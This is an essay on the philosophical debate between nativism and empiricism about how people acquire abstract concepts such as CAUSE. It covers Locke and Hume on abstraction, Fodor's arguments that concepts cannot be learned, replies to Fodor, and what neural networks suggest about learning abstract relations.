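# Nativism and Empiricism about the Origin of Abstract Concepts, and What Counts as Learning

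## The two positions and why learning matters to the dispute

Nativism and empiricism are rival accounts of where the mind gets its concepts. Philosophers have argued over them since antiquity, and linguists and psychologists have joined in over the last sixty years. The two sides disagree most sharply about abstract concepts, a standard example being CAUSE. (Writers in the field print the names of concepts in capitals.) Someone watching one billiard ball hit another sees the first ball move, hears a click and sees the second ball move. None of this seems to be a sensation of causing, as David Hume remarked of billiard balls in 1748 (Hume Texts Online). Yet people think, without effort, that the first ball made the second one move. They have the concept CAUSE, and it is not obvious where they got it.

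Empiricists hold that people acquire concepts mainly from sensory representations, through learning mechanisms that work the same way whatever the subject matter. On this view, a child puts CAUSE together from what she sees, hears and feels, using the same mental equipment she uses to learn the way to school. Nativists hold that for many concepts this is not enough, and that the child also needs unlearned equipment specialised for particular subject matters. For CAUSE, that could be the concept itself or a mechanism tuned to causal sequences. Some recent authors call nativism "rationalism", but a modern nativist need not accept what the older rationalists also believed, that reason can discover truths about the world without help from the senses.

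### Concepts and how people come to have them

A concept, as most cognitive scientists use the word, is a mental representation that can be part of a thought. The concept DOG is part of the thought that dogs bark, and can be used again in the thought that dogs dream. Philosophers also use the word in two other ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005). Some take CAT to be an ability, roughly the ability to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them. Others take it to be an abstract object, the meaning that people grasp when they understand the word "cat". On either view, one can still ask how people come to have the ability or grasp the meaning.

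Different people must be able to have the same concept. The philosophers Gross and Rey stress this requirement in *Innateness*, since without it nobody could share a thought with someone else or remember a thought of their own. The requirement makes it harder than it looks to explain how children acquire concepts. No two children have the same experiences, yet they must end up with the same concepts, such as DOG and CAUSE.

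A complex concept has other concepts as parts, as BLACK SWAN contains BLACK and SWAN. A primitive concept has no concepts as parts; RED is a plausible example. Philosophers dispute how many of the concepts behind single words are primitive. On one old theory, BACHELOR consists of UNMARRIED and MAN, and most other concepts have similar definitions, but convincing definitions have turned out to be rare. The dispute matters here because the origin of primitive concepts is harder to explain. Someone who has BLACK and SWAN can combine them without ever having seen a black swan, but a primitive concept can't be built from other concepts in this way.

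A mind's primitive concepts and its rules for combining them determine its expressive power, the range of things it can represent. A mind with only RED, SQUARE and a way of joining them can think of red squares, but it can never combine these concepts into a thought about what might have been.

An abstract concept is a concept of something that sensory features alone cannot pick out. Red things share a look, but seven coins, seven knocks on a door and seven days share no look or sound, so SEVEN is abstract. JUSTICE is too. Abstract concepts can be complex, like THE CAUSE OF THE FIRE, and primitive concepts can be sensory, like RED. Empiricists have the most trouble with concepts that seem to be both abstract and primitive, and CAUSE may well be one.

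Acquiring a concept means coming to have it in any way. Learning is one way, and there may be others. Gross and Rey mention a species of canary that can acquire its song either by learning it or through the action of hormones. For concepts, the corresponding contrast is between hypothesis testing and triggering. A child tests a hypothesis when she guesses that "dog" applies to every four-legged animal, calls a cow a dog, and drops the guess when somebody corrects her. Her experience gives her evidence about what the concept applies to. In triggering, an experience causes a concept to appear without giving any such evidence. René Descartes thought of TRIANGLE in roughly this way. Nobody has ever seen a perfect triangle, but the imperfect figures people see prompt the mind to produce the idea. Nativists like to compare triggering with the immune system. The immunologist Niels Jerne proposed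 that the body already has its antibodies before any infection, and that a germ merely activates the right one.

### From the *Meno* to Chomsky

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates questions an enslaved boy who has had no lessons in geometry, and the boy arrives at a version of the Pythagorean theorem. Socrates concludes that the boy is recollecting something he already knew. Sceptics have long replied that the questions give him the answers. *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges the scene to be better teaching than argument.

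John Locke opened his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) with an attack on innate principles and ideas. If "whatsoever is, is" were innate, he argued, everyone would assent to it, but small children cannot even understand it. If nativists reply that children have only the capacity to know it, then everything people ever come to know is innate in that sense, and the doctrine is trivial. Leibniz, in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, looked for a position in between. He held that ideas are innate in the mind as a figure of Hercules is in a block of marble whose veins already mark it out, though a sculptor must still work to uncover it. Locke never answered. He died at about the time Leibniz finished the book, which was published some fifty years after Leibniz's death, according to Bennett's *Leibniz's New Essays*.

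By then the empiricists were winning, and philosophers came to regard innate ideas as a relic of theology. The linguist Noam Chomsky revived them in the 1960s. He argued that children master elaborate grammars that the speech they hear does not determine, and so must contribute something innate. Other researchers applied this "poverty of the stimulus" argument to objects, number and morals, and in 1975 the philosopher Jerry Fodor extended nativism to nearly every concept that a single word expresses. Machery (2026), reviewing Nicholas Shea's *Concepts at the Interface*, sees philosophers' interest in concepts picking up after a fifteen-year lull.

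### Why nobody defends a blank slate

Locke applied the image of a blank slate to ideas and principles, not to the mind's abilities. He took it for granted that the mind can compound simple ideas, compare them and abstract from them. Popular accounts often leave this out when they present the dispute as one between people who believe in innate equipment and people who think the mind starts out blank.

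If a child and a rock spend a year in the same garden, only the child will learn anything about it. As the philosophers Margolis and Laurence observe in *In Defense of Nativism*, something has to explain the difference, and nativists and empiricists usually agree that it is innate. It cannot all be learned, because a creature needs some means of learning before it can learn anything. The philosopher W. V. Quine, who was not a nativist, said that even the behaviourist, who explains conduct by past rewards and punishments, is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". He thought children have unlearned standards of similarity. Without them, a child who had seen one green leaf would have no reason to group the next green thing with it instead of with something yellow.

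Locke argued that empiricism is the simpler theory, because everybody agrees that people learn from experience and only the nativist adds something further. The contemporary empiricist Jesse Prinz has revived the argument, claiming that one basic way of acquiring concepts is simpler than two. But empiricists also need an unlearned starting point, so the choice is between a small one and a large one, and it is not clear that the small one is simpler once we consider the rest of biology. Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, points out that the human body consists of specialised, evolved systems and that spiders do not learn to spin webs. A mind with only general-purpose equipment would be an exception. Chomsky (1977), in *Empiricism and Rationalism*, similarly complained that empiricists accept that the body has complex, genetically determined organs but study the mind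 as if it belonged to some other order of things. These comparisons make specialised mental equipment unsurprising, but they do not show that there is any for the concept CAUSE.

### What the two sides disagree about

If both sides believe in unlearned equipment, they must disagree about what it includes. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, call this equipment the acquisition base. It contains every psychological structure that a person did not acquire through learning or any other psychological process, and from which she ultimately acquires all her concepts. Quine's standards of similarity would belong to it.

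Empiricists posit little in the unlearned base beyond sensory and motor representations and some domain-general mechanisms, which apply to any subject matter. Association, for example, can link thunder with lightning or a name with a face. Nativists accept all this and add domain-specific mechanisms, such as a system that learns new faces but does not help with recognizing teapots, and usually some abstract representations. The two positions therefore differ by degree, and a person can consistently be a nativist about faces and an empiricist about chess.

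The best-known nativist proposal of recent decades is core cognition, worked out mainly by the developmental psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke. Core cognition consists of early, specialised systems for representing a few important kinds of thing. The system for objects, for instance, represents a block as still existing when it is behind a screen. Carey counts three such systems, for objects, agents and number. Spelke counts six, adding places, forms and social beings. Carey also treats the concept CAUSE as innate, but places it outside the three systems, in the part of the mind that combines their results. It lets a child judge that an object moved because a person pushed it. Neither psychologist thinks that children are born with all the concepts adults have, and Carey argues at length that they later learn new ones, including those of the whole numbers.

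Nativists, then, can believe in learning, and most do. Margolis and Laurence even describe nativism as a framework for explaining it. Suppose a child learns the concept CAUSE through an unlearned mechanism that works only on causal sequences. CAUSE is then a learned concept, and the nativist is still right about it. The question "innate or learned?" is therefore misleading in this case. Laurence and Margolis (2024) maintain in *The Building Blocks of Thought* that active participants in the debate have misunderstood the debate as widely as its critics have.

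A second question concerns the word "unlearned". Biological definitions of "innate" have not worked well. One cannot define innate traits as those that come from the genes, because practically every trait, including eye colour, results from genes and environment together. Nor can one define them as traits that appear in every normal environment. Gross and Rey discuss the belief that one has a nose, which people would form almost anywhere but presumably learn. Such difficulties help explain the appeal of a shorter definition. "Innate", Carey wrote in 2009, "simply means unlearned". This definition needs some refinement, because some traits are neither learned nor innate. For example, the railway worker Phineas Gage's personality changed after an iron rod went through his frontal lobes. Still, the definition comes close to what psychologists and philosophers of mind have usually been arguing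 about.

If "innate" means "not learned", the dispute between nativists and empiricists is only as clear as the idea of learning, and people do not agree on what learning is. Some count any lasting mental change that experience brings about. Others require that the experience serve as evidence. A child who sees a few wobbly figures and comes away with TRIANGLE has learned the concept on the first view, but perhaps not on the second. Framing the dispute in terms of the acquisition base does not remove the difficulty, because the base is defined as whatever is not learned or otherwise psychologically acquired.

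Cain is not much troubled by this sort of worry. He says one can ask what is innate without a settled account of innateness, just as one can ask what people know without a settled theory of knowledge. This reply is fair as long as the parties agree about the plain cases and differ only over the marginal ones. But with concepts, a central case is unclear. Someone encounters a few examples of a thing and afterwards has a primitive concept of it that she did not have before. Gross and Rey accept that the dispute then depends heavily on what counts as learning, and they think that, for some of these debates at least, this may be appropriate.

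## Forming abstract concepts by abstraction from experience

Traditional empiricists hold that people form concepts by abstracting them from a few examples. A person perceives several things, attends to what they have in common, ignores their differences, and keeps what remains as a representation of everything of that kind, including things she has never encountered. She can then combine such representations into others. Abstraction in this sense is a process, and it can produce sensory concepts such as RED as well as abstract ones. Empiricists and nativists disagree about whether it can also produce SEVEN and CAUSE.

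### Locke's triangle

Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, describes a child who at first has ideas only of particular people, such as her nurse and her mother. Later she notices that many other things resemble them in shape and other qualities, so she forms an idea that fits all of them and learns to call it "man". Locke insists that she adds nothing new and only leaves out of her ideas of Peter, James, Mary and Jane whatever is peculiar to each. He treats simple qualities the same way. When the mind sees in chalk or snow today the same colour it received from milk yesterday, it considers the colour alone and lets it stand for every instance.

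Locke thought people form complex ideas by combining simpler ones. A child who has noticed only gold's bright yellow calls the yellow in a peacock's tail gold too. Someone who has looked more carefully adds great weight to the idea, and others add that gold melts and can be hammered into shape. In his view, all ideas are built from what people sense and what they notice about the workings of their own minds. As support, he pointed out that many words for things beyond the senses began as words for things people can sense. "Spirit", for example, first meant breath. This is weak evidence about where concepts come from, because people can use an old word for a concept they already have.

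Suppose a child has seen a slice of toast cut from corner to corner, the gable of a house, and a sail. To form the concept TRIANGLE, she leaves out their colours and sizes. She must also leave out the toast's right angle, the gable's two equal sides and the sail's three unequal ones, so that only a closed figure with three straight sides remains. Locke admitted that forming the general idea of a triangle takes some skill, because it can't be of any one kind of triangle but must be "all and none of these at once".

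The Irish philosopher George Berkeley criticized Locke's account of the general idea of a triangle. Both men thought of ideas as something like mental pictures, and a picture of a triangle must have angles of some particular size. It can't have no particular angles, or all of them at once. Berkeley also found it hard to believe that two children couldn't chat about their sugar-plums until they had "tacked together numberless inconsistencies". In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Cameron Buckner ranks Locke's passage among the most "snarked about" in the history of philosophy.

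Berkeley's objection works against pictures, but a mental representation need not be a picture. The description "closed figure with three straight sides" doesn't mention angles and contains no contradiction. Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas*, therefore think that Berkeley's criticism does little harm to a modern defender of abstraction. It may not even harm Locke. The dissertation *Locke and Reid on Abstraction* (1986) defends a reading on which Locke escapes the objection and comes close to Berkeley's own view.

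On that view, people reason about triangles in general by using a particular one. Suppose a geometer proves something about a line an inch long. If the proof doesn't depend on the line's length, the line can stand for all lines. Hume agreed, and gave words a larger role. The word "triangle" may bring to mind an equilateral triangle, but if someone then concludes that all triangles have equal angles, she will think of triangles with other shapes and notice her mistake. Collier (2005), in *Hume and cognitive science*, finds this theory plausible and notes that a version of it still has defenders. However, Hume could not explain how the mind finds the right examples at the right moment, and attributed this to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

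### Hume on CAUSE

Locke's child can form the concept PERSON by leaving details out of her ideas of particular people, because those ideas already contain the features she keeps. She does not seem able to form CAUSE this way. If nobody has a sensation of causing, then once she leaves out the colours and sounds of colliding billiard balls, nothing is left from which to form CAUSE.

Hume held that every simple idea copies an earlier impression, by which he meant a sensation or a feeling, so he looked for the impression behind CAUSE in *Section XIV* of the part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) on knowledge and probability. He finds that in a single collision between two balls, the balls touch and one moves before the other, but he finds no third relation between them. Repeated collisions reveal nothing new in the balls, since the hundredth looks just like the first, and mere repetition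 of the same thing cannot produce a new idea. But the repetition changes the observer. After enough collisions, when she sees one ball roll towards another, habit leads her to think of the second ball's movement, and to do so more vividly than she otherwise would. She feels this transition in her mind. Hume concludes that the idea of necessary connection copies this feeling, and that people then imagine they have found the connection in the balls.

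This account explains why nobody can point to the causing, and it requires only association and inward feeling, which any empiricist accepts. It is not circular, because the observer does not have to think of habit as a cause, even though habit must in fact cause the expectation.

It is less clear that she ends up with the right concept. A feeling of expectation seems suited to giving her the concept EXPECTATION. To think that the first ball made the second one move, she has to take her feeling as a sign of something in the balls, and the theory does not explain how she could represent that. Hume would reply that there is no such thing in the balls, and that people only seem to be thinking of one. In that case he has explained a substitute for the concept people appear to have. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid objected that, on Hume's account, night would cause day, since day always follows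 night and everyone expects it to. Perhaps people learn to make exceptions for such pairs, but to do so they need some grasp of the difference between a cause of an event and something that regularly comes before it, which is what Hume set out to explain.

### Attending to what the instances share

Even a seemingly easy concept like WHITE is difficult to explain by abstraction. To attend to the colour that milk and snow share, a child apparently has to represent that colour already, in which case she does not acquire the concept by attending. Laurence and Margolis develop this worry by asking how a child who sees some snowballs represents them before she begins to abstract.

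If she represents each snowball as cold, spherical and white, the account is circular, because she uses WHITE to form WHITE. Suppose instead that she represents no features and merely picks out each snowball, as one does by pointing at something and thinking THIS. Then she has no reason to group the snowballs together. Even if she did, her list, THIS AND THIS AND THIS, would not extend to the next snowball or single out whiteness rather than coldness.

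Reid held that the whiteness of one sheet of paper is a different thing from the whiteness of another. So perhaps the child begins by representing this snowball's whiteness and that snowball's whiteness, without needing a general concept. She must still notice that the two are alike. She can't use a general concept SIMILAR, because abstraction would have to explain that concept too, and it would not help much anyway, since any two things are similar in countless ways. She might instead represent each likeness as a particular thing of its own. But three white things would then give her three likenesses, and to see that these have anything in common, she would need to represent further likenesses between them, and so on in an endless series that a finite mind cannot work through.

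Alternatively, a single representation without parts might stand for a cold, spherical, white thing as a whole. But a hundred basic features have 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, and the child would need a separate representation for each. She also could not single out the white. Berkeley and Hume do without abstract ideas but still face this problem. Someone who uses the image of one snowball to think about white things has to ignore its shape and attend to its colour, and Hume simply assumes that people notice resemblances.

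Laurence and Margolis offer this argument as an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. They admit that causal contact with white things might produce WHITE without any representations as input, but reply that this process would be mysterious and hard to distinguish from triggering an innate concept. They conclude that some general representations are innate. Empiricists can accept this more easily than it may seem, because a representation can be both general and sensory. For example, an unlearned representation of one particular shade of white is sensory, but it applies to everything of that shade.

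### Abstraction with a head start

Laurence and Margolis think that abstraction works if the child starts with a little more, and they take the main idea from Quine. In Quine's theory of word learning, a learner can tell fine shades of color apart, and judge how similar they are, without having learned to. We can picture the shades as points in a space, with similar shades close together. Other people approve when she calls snow, paper and milk "white" and correct her when she calls a lemon "white". From these reactions, she gradually marks off a region of the space that contains the approved shades and leaves out the others.

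Quine described this in terms of behaviour. On his account, a person responds alike to two shades because she has an innate disposition to do so. Laurence and Margolis object that this restates the fact that needs explaining. They replace the dispositions with mental representations of shades and computations that order them and mark off regions. The resulting concept WHITE is more general than any of the representations used to form it, so the child has learned something by abstraction, even though abstraction does not explain where every general representation comes from.

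Whether this supports empiricism depends on the details, as research on colour shows. The Berinmo of Papua New Guinea have five basic colour terms, one of which covers yellow and many shades that English speakers call green. One would expect such differences if children started with a colour space without borders and learned the borders from their language. But some evidence suggests that the space has borders from the start. Marc Bornstein and colleagues showed four-month-old infants a blue light of 480 nanometres until they lost interest. The infants then looked longer at a green light of 510 nanometres than at another blue of 450, although both were equally far from the first in wavelength. Terry Regier and colleagues compared colour words in 110 languages of non-industrial societies, and found that the best examples of these words tended to cluster around the best examples of the English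 words black, white, red, yellow, green and blue.

Laurence and Margolis do not try to settle whether abstraction is empiricist or nativist. A theory of abstraction is empiricist if a general-purpose procedure marks off regions in a smooth space, and nativist if the space has built-in borders or specialised rules guide the choice of regions. They maintain this conclusion in the chapter "Abstraction and the Allure of Illusory Explanation" of their 2024 book. We therefore have to ask what a child abstracted a concept from. For WHITE, the obvious answer is a space of shades, but it is much harder to think of a sensory space with a region for CAUSE.

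### CAUSE and SEVEN in sensory terms

In her *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), Carey considers the classical empiricist project doomed because perceptual features cannot express the meanings of most words, including "cause", "good", "seven", "gold" and "dog". Causing cannot be defined as touching something that then moves at once, since the sun warms a stone without touching it, and an insult can cause anger without moving anything. The definition also picks the wrong cause when a hidden magnet sets a ball rolling at the instant another ball touches it. "Seven" is even harder to define this way, because groups of seven share no look or sound that a definition could mention.

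Carey argues that learning by association would not give a baby the concept OBJECT, which is the concept of a thing that continues to exist when it is out of sight. A baby could learn by association that when a patch slides out of sight behind another patch, a similar one usually comes out on the other side, but this would only be knowledge about patches and edges. Carey knows of no proposed mechanism by which a creature without language could get from perceptual representations to representations of objects, agency, number or causality.

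The argument about babies is stronger than the argument about definitions, although somebody may yet propose a mechanism. Convincing definitions are rare in any vocabulary, so the lack of a sensory definition of DOG is not a problem specific to sensory vocabulary. An empiricist can reply that concepts do not need definitions.

### Concepts as stored perceptions

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz both adopt this solution. *How Do Ideas Become General* cites them as theorists who treat concepts as built from perceptual representations.

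In Barsalou's 1999 theory, someone who sees a car attends to parts of the experience, such as the look of the wheels and the sound of the engine, and her brain stores a record of them. The records of many cars build up into what he calls a simulator. To think of a car is to run the simulator, which partly re-creates the experience of perceiving one. The theory covers abstract concepts by letting these records include whole situations and inner states. For example, someone hears that there is a balloon above a cloud, simulates the scene, looks up, and finds that the simulation fits what she sees. After many such experiences she has a simulator for this kind of fit, and Barsalou takes it to capture one everyday sense of TRUTH.

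Prinz, in *Furnishing the Mind* (2002), likewise holds that concepts are perceptual representations, stored in long-term memory, that a person can call up to stand in for a category. DOG might be a network of remembered looks, barks and smells. The network represents dogs because dogs reliably activate it and because encounters with dogs established it, so it doesn't have to define them. Prinz can extend this account to abstract concepts because people can detect many things through their signs. A doctor recognises measles by the spots, though the spots are not the disease. In the same way, CAUSE might consist of stored perceptions of pushes, collisions and physical effort that respond to cases of causing, though none of them is a perception of causing itself.

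Cartoons of pushes also activate a child's stored perceptions of pushes, but a pill that causes sleep does not. Something must make these perceptions represent causing in general, rather than pushing or whatever looks like pushing. The child's past experience does not determine which of these they represent, because every event she stored was both a push and a case of causing.

Barsalou's theory faces the question about the snowballs again, because it relies on selective attention to pick out what the brain records, and something must direct a person's attention to the fit between a simulation and a scene. *How Do Ideas Become General* tries to avoid this circle by holding that what people already know strongly shapes what they perceive. This may explain a person's later concepts better than her first. An empiricist could also say that attention has unlearned biases, as it may for shades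 of colour, but adding enough biases specifically for causes or numbers would make her a nativist.

### What neural networks contribute

Buckner thinks that deep convolutional neural networks show how abstraction can work without special equipment. These are programs with many layers of simple units, whose connections change as the program trains on examples. The early layers search every part of an image for the same small patterns. Each further layer converts the image into a form less sensitive to what Buckner calls nuisance variation, such as position or angle, until photographs of very different chairs have similar representations. On this model, a mind converts each triangle it sees into a format in which the differences between triangles count for little, so it does not have to strip features from a picture of one. Buckner adds that the process can also run in reverse, from the general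 representation to particular examples, a task Hume assigned to a magical faculty.

When he wrote in 2018, such networks were already labelling photographs and helping the program AlphaGo beat champions at the board game Go, and he took this range of tasks as a sign of domain-general learning. He claimed to explain how an individual sorts things into categories, not how people come to share concepts with common standards of correctness. According to the commentary *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), in his later book he defends a form of empiricism that posits several domain-general modules.

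A nativist can answer that these networks also have built-in structure. Engineers design them to search every part of an image for the same patterns, on the assumption that things look much the same wherever they are. Margolis and Laurence also hold, though not with networks in mind, that the poverty of children's experience is a reason to posit more innate structure. A network trained on a huge collection of labelled photographs does not have that limitation. Chairs also look somewhat alike, whereas instances of more abstract concepts may not.

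Two identical cups look nothing like two identical shoes, but the members of each pair are the same as each other. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that by 2023 researchers had trained networks by the standard method to apply this relation to new items. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) tested far larger models that handle both images and text. They showed each model two pictures with the same nonsense label, both with three shapes in the same pattern, such as small-large-small. They then asked whether the label also fitted a new picture with the earlier shapes in a different pattern or one with new shapes in the same pattern. When answering directly, the commercial models chose the picture with the same pattern in between 32 per cent (GPT-5.4-mini) and 100 per cent (GPT-5.4) of trials. In models that the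 researchers could inspect, early layers grouped the pictures by their objects and late layers by their pattern.

The first and third items in a small-large-small pattern are the same size, so these models do represent an abstract relation, sameness. As far as anyone knows, their designers built in no special component for it, which supports empiricism. The models are weaker evidence for empiricism about children, because they also trained on enormous amounts of human writing, in which people constantly use the word "same" and state which things are the same.

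## Fodor's argument that concepts cannot be learned

A child who tries to abstract WHITE from snowballs seems to need the concept WHITE before she starts. Jerry Fodor argued that the same is true of anyone who tries to learn any concept, by any method. He published three versions of the argument, in *The Language of Thought* (1975), "The Present Status of the Innateness Controversy" (1981), and *LOT 2* (2008), the sequel to the 1975 book. The versions reach different conclusions, so a reply that defeats one may not defeat another.

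### Learning as guessing and checking

Fodor reserves the word "learning" for cases where experience gives evidence about what a concept applies to. So someone who acquired the concept COW by swallowing a pill or hitting her head would not have learned it. He then claims that the only way to learn a concept is to test hypotheses.

Psychologists have studied this kind of learning in the laboratory since the 1950s. Participants see objects of various sizes, colours and shapes, and try to work out which ones a made-up word applies to. In an example from *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025), "dax" means anything small or red. Suppose a participant considers four possible meanings and initially thinks the simpler ones more likely. The experimenter shows her a small blue object and then a large red one, and tells her that each is a dax.

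| Guess about "dax" | At the start | After the small blue dax | After the large red dax |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMALL | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| RED | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| SMALL AND RED | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| SMALL OR RED | 20% | 40% | 100% |

These figures follow from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The probability of a hypothesis *h* after the learner has seen data *d* is

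P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

where the sum covers every hypothesis she is considering. If daxes were the red things, the small blue object would not be a dax, so P(d | h) is 0 for RED, and the same goes for SMALL AND RED. For SMALL it is 1, and the new probability of SMALL is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6.

The participant ends up certain that daxes are the things that are small or red. But she needed SMALL, RED and OR to frame that guess, and it was on her list before she saw any objects. The evidence raised her confidence in it from 20 to 100 per cent but gave her no new concepts. If she had lacked OR, the two objects would have ruled out her other three guesses and left her with none. Fodor called this process the fixation of belief, and denied that anyone gets new concepts from it. Rule and Piantadosi think the point also applies to neural networks, since a network's designer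 determines in advance what strengths its connections can have, and training only selects among them.

### 1975: learning cannot add expressive power

We can set out the argument of 1975 in four steps.

1. To learn a concept is to frame a hypothesis about what falls under it and to confirm the hypothesis from experience.
2. A learner can frame a hypothesis only with concepts she already has.
3. So a hypothesis that she confirms never represents anything that she could not represent before.
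4. So learning cannot increase the expressive power of her mind.

If the concept a learner is trying to acquire is primitive, no combination of her other concepts is equivalent to it, so she can frame the right hypothesis only if she already has the concept. If it is complex, she can build it from concepts she has, but then her mind could already represent it. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to writing programs in Python. People write new ones every day, but none of them enables Python to express anything it could not express before.

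Step 2 is hard to deny. Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, argues that any learner, human or computer, must have a built-in space of hypotheses. The blog post *Fodor on Concepts* (2013) defends Fodor on the same ground. Induction helps people choose among hypotheses but does not supply them.

Empiricists can accept it too. Locke's child starts with simple sensory ideas and a few ways of combining them, which she can use without end. She never exceeds the expressive power she started with, and she does not need to if sensory ideas are enough to make up CAUSE and SEVEN. Locke already faced the difficulty of showing that they are enough, and the 1975 argument does not make it worse. The argument does rule out one reply, that the child starts with sensory concepts alone and later learns concepts that no combination of them could express.

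Fodor was also reasoning about a mind with unlimited memory and time. Rule and Piantadosi object that real people have neither, and that a mind able to carry out every possible computation would have no expressive power left to gain. Their larger objection is that an argument about an idealised mind leaves open what a real four-year-old can think.

Fodor's 1975 book mainly defends the view that people think in a "language of thought", an inner system of symbols that combine much as words do. He did not say clearly whether someone who puts together a new complex concept has learned it. He also made no sustained case that most concepts are primitive, which he needed in order to conclude that most are unlearned.

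### 1981: most word-sized concepts are primitive

Fodor made this case in 1981. The following steps simplify the reconstruction in Laurence and Margolis's *Radical Concept Nativism* (2002). A word-sized concept, such as CAT or BROCCOLI, is one that people express with a single word.

1. Miracles and futuristic surgery aside, people either learn a concept or have it innately.
2. If they learn it, they do so by testing hypotheses.
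3. Only a complex concept can be learned by testing hypotheses.
4. Most word-sized concepts are primitive.
5. So most word-sized concepts are innate.

Premise 3 depends on a difference between GREEN and GREEN OR SQUARE. Suppose a participant has to discover that "flurg" means green. She needs the concept GREEN both to frame the right hypothesis and to notice that all the flurg cards have been green. If "flurg" means green or square, however, she can record the evidence without the concept GREEN OR SQUARE, by noting that this flurg card is green and that one is square. She can then assemble the concept from its parts as she frames the hypothesis. Fodor suggested that she might at first be able to use such a concept only in the hypothesis, and not in the rest of her thinking until she had confirmed it. In that case, she would acquire the concept by learning.

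Fodor defended premise 4 by trying to define ordinary words and finding counterexamples to the definitions. One might say that to paint something is to cover it with paint. But when a paint factory explodes and covers the bystanders, it does not paint them, so perhaps a person has to do the covering. Someone who kicks over a bucket and covers her shoes has not painted them, so she must do it on purpose. Michelangelo covered the Sistine Chapel ceiling with paint on purpose, but he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling, so covering the thing must be the painter's main purpose. Yet when Michelangelo dipped his brush, his main purpose at that moment was to cover its tip with paint, and he was not painting his brush.

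Fodor gave up trying to define "paint" at this point. Laurence and Margolis suspect that "he painted his brush" may be odd to say without being false. Even so, Fodor's examples make it hard to believe that a child learns the verb by confirming a definition of it.

Many psychologists think a concept has a looser structure, a prototype, which consists of features that its instances tend to have. Fodor objected that prototypes do not combine the way concepts do. Dogs and cats are typical pets and a trout is a typical fish, but a typical pet fish is more like a goldfish. Anyone can also think about grandmothers most of whose grandchildren are married to dentists, but there is no typical grandmother of this kind.

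An English-speaking adult knows at least 60,000 words. If Fodor is right, she has tens of thousands of concepts that she did not learn, including CARBURETOR. In his view, experience triggers such concepts, so babies do not think about carburetors, and a person may never have the experience that triggers a particular concept. He still seems to have been uneasy about the conclusion that so many concepts are unlearned, and told his readers, "I am not convinced myself."

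Hilary Putnam replied that evolution could not have foreseen carburetors and bureaucrats, and so could not have equipped people with concepts of them. This is a good reason to doubt Fodor's conclusion, but it does not show which premise is false. Laurence and Margolis compare Fodor's argument to Zeno's argument that nobody can cross a room, which is worth studying because its mistake is hard to find.

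Several linguists and psychologists, including Ray Jackendoff and Steven Pinker, accept Fodor's reasoning but reject premise 4. They look for structure inside the meanings of words. On one such analysis, LIFT consists of CAUSE, GO and UP, since to lift a thing is to cause it to go up. If many verbs work like this, far fewer concepts need to be innate. But this doesn't help an empiricist who is worried about CAUSE, because the analysis treats CAUSE as a primitive.

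### 2008: complex concepts cannot be learned either

By 2008 Fodor had decided that the dispute over definitions did not matter. He now thought he could know, without evidence from psychology or linguistics, that "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused".

1. If people learn concepts, they do so by testing hypotheses.
2. To learn a concept C by testing hypotheses, a learner must consider the hypothesis that certain things are C, and so must think of things as C.
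3. Anyone who can think of things as C has the concept C.
4. So the learner must have C before she can learn it.
5. So nobody can learn any concept, primitive or complex.

His example is GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. To learn this concept, a participant has to consider the hypothesis that the things in question are the ones that are green or triangular. That requires thinking of things as green or triangular, so she already has the concept and cannot learn it. The same goes for the participant who worked out what a dax is. In 1981 Fodor could still say that she learned SMALL OR RED when she confirmed her guess, but in 2008 he held that she had the concept as soon as she could make the guess.

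Fodor's argument applies even to concepts that have definitions. He made this point at a symposium transcribed in the Cognitive Science Society's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005). Suppose that BACHELOR is simply the concept of an unmarried man. To test whether "bachelor" means unmarried man, a child must be able to think about unmarried men. She therefore already has the concept BACHELOR and can learn only which word expresses it.

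Much depends on premise 3. Fodor complained at the symposium that psychologists had long identified having a concept with being able to sort things, so that a child has DOG if she can tell dogs from other animals. If they are right, a person could frame a hypothesis about dogs before she could pick them out, and so before she had the concept. Fodor thought they had the order backwards. People sort dogs by thinking about which things are dogs, and they can think about many things they cannot sort. Most people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but they can wonder whether the tree in front of them is an elm. This seems right, and it means that critics who want to defend the learning of complex concepts should look for the mistake elsewhere.

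### The dancer

Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, think that Fodor paid too much attention to the moment when the learner hits on the right hypothesis, and too little to what comes before it. They describe a woman who misses the class on Maxwell's Rant in a Scottish country dancing course. The dance is a sequence of eight moves, all of which she already knows. The next time her classmates practise it, she watches from the side and tries to represent the sequence to herself. She gets some of it wrong, watches again, corrects her mistakes and fills in gaps until she is missing only one move. Then she watches once more and sees that the dancers "cast up" just before the final turn.

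She is now sure of every move and of their order, but she has not yet had a thought that contains the whole sequence. She then puts the moves together and forms the complex concept of the dance. She collected all her evidence before she formed the concept, so she did not need the concept to collect it. People could learn a recipe, a knot or a chess strategy in the same way. Fodor claimed to know in advance that no such case was possible, so one case would refute him.

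A less confident dancer might form the concept of the whole dance, wonder whether she had it right, and go on watching. She has the concept before she finishes checking. Margolis and Laurence offer three ways of describing her, none of which makes the learning circular. First, she may have learned the concept when she built it from her observations, and afterwards learned that it fits the dance. Second, the later checking may make the earlier event a case of learning. They compare this to the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of a man who poisons a traveller's water, where pouring the poison is a killing only because the traveller later dies. Third, learning may be an extended process that includes both forming the concept and confirming it. This last description seems the most natural, as nobody expects a person to finish learning something the moment she first grasps it.

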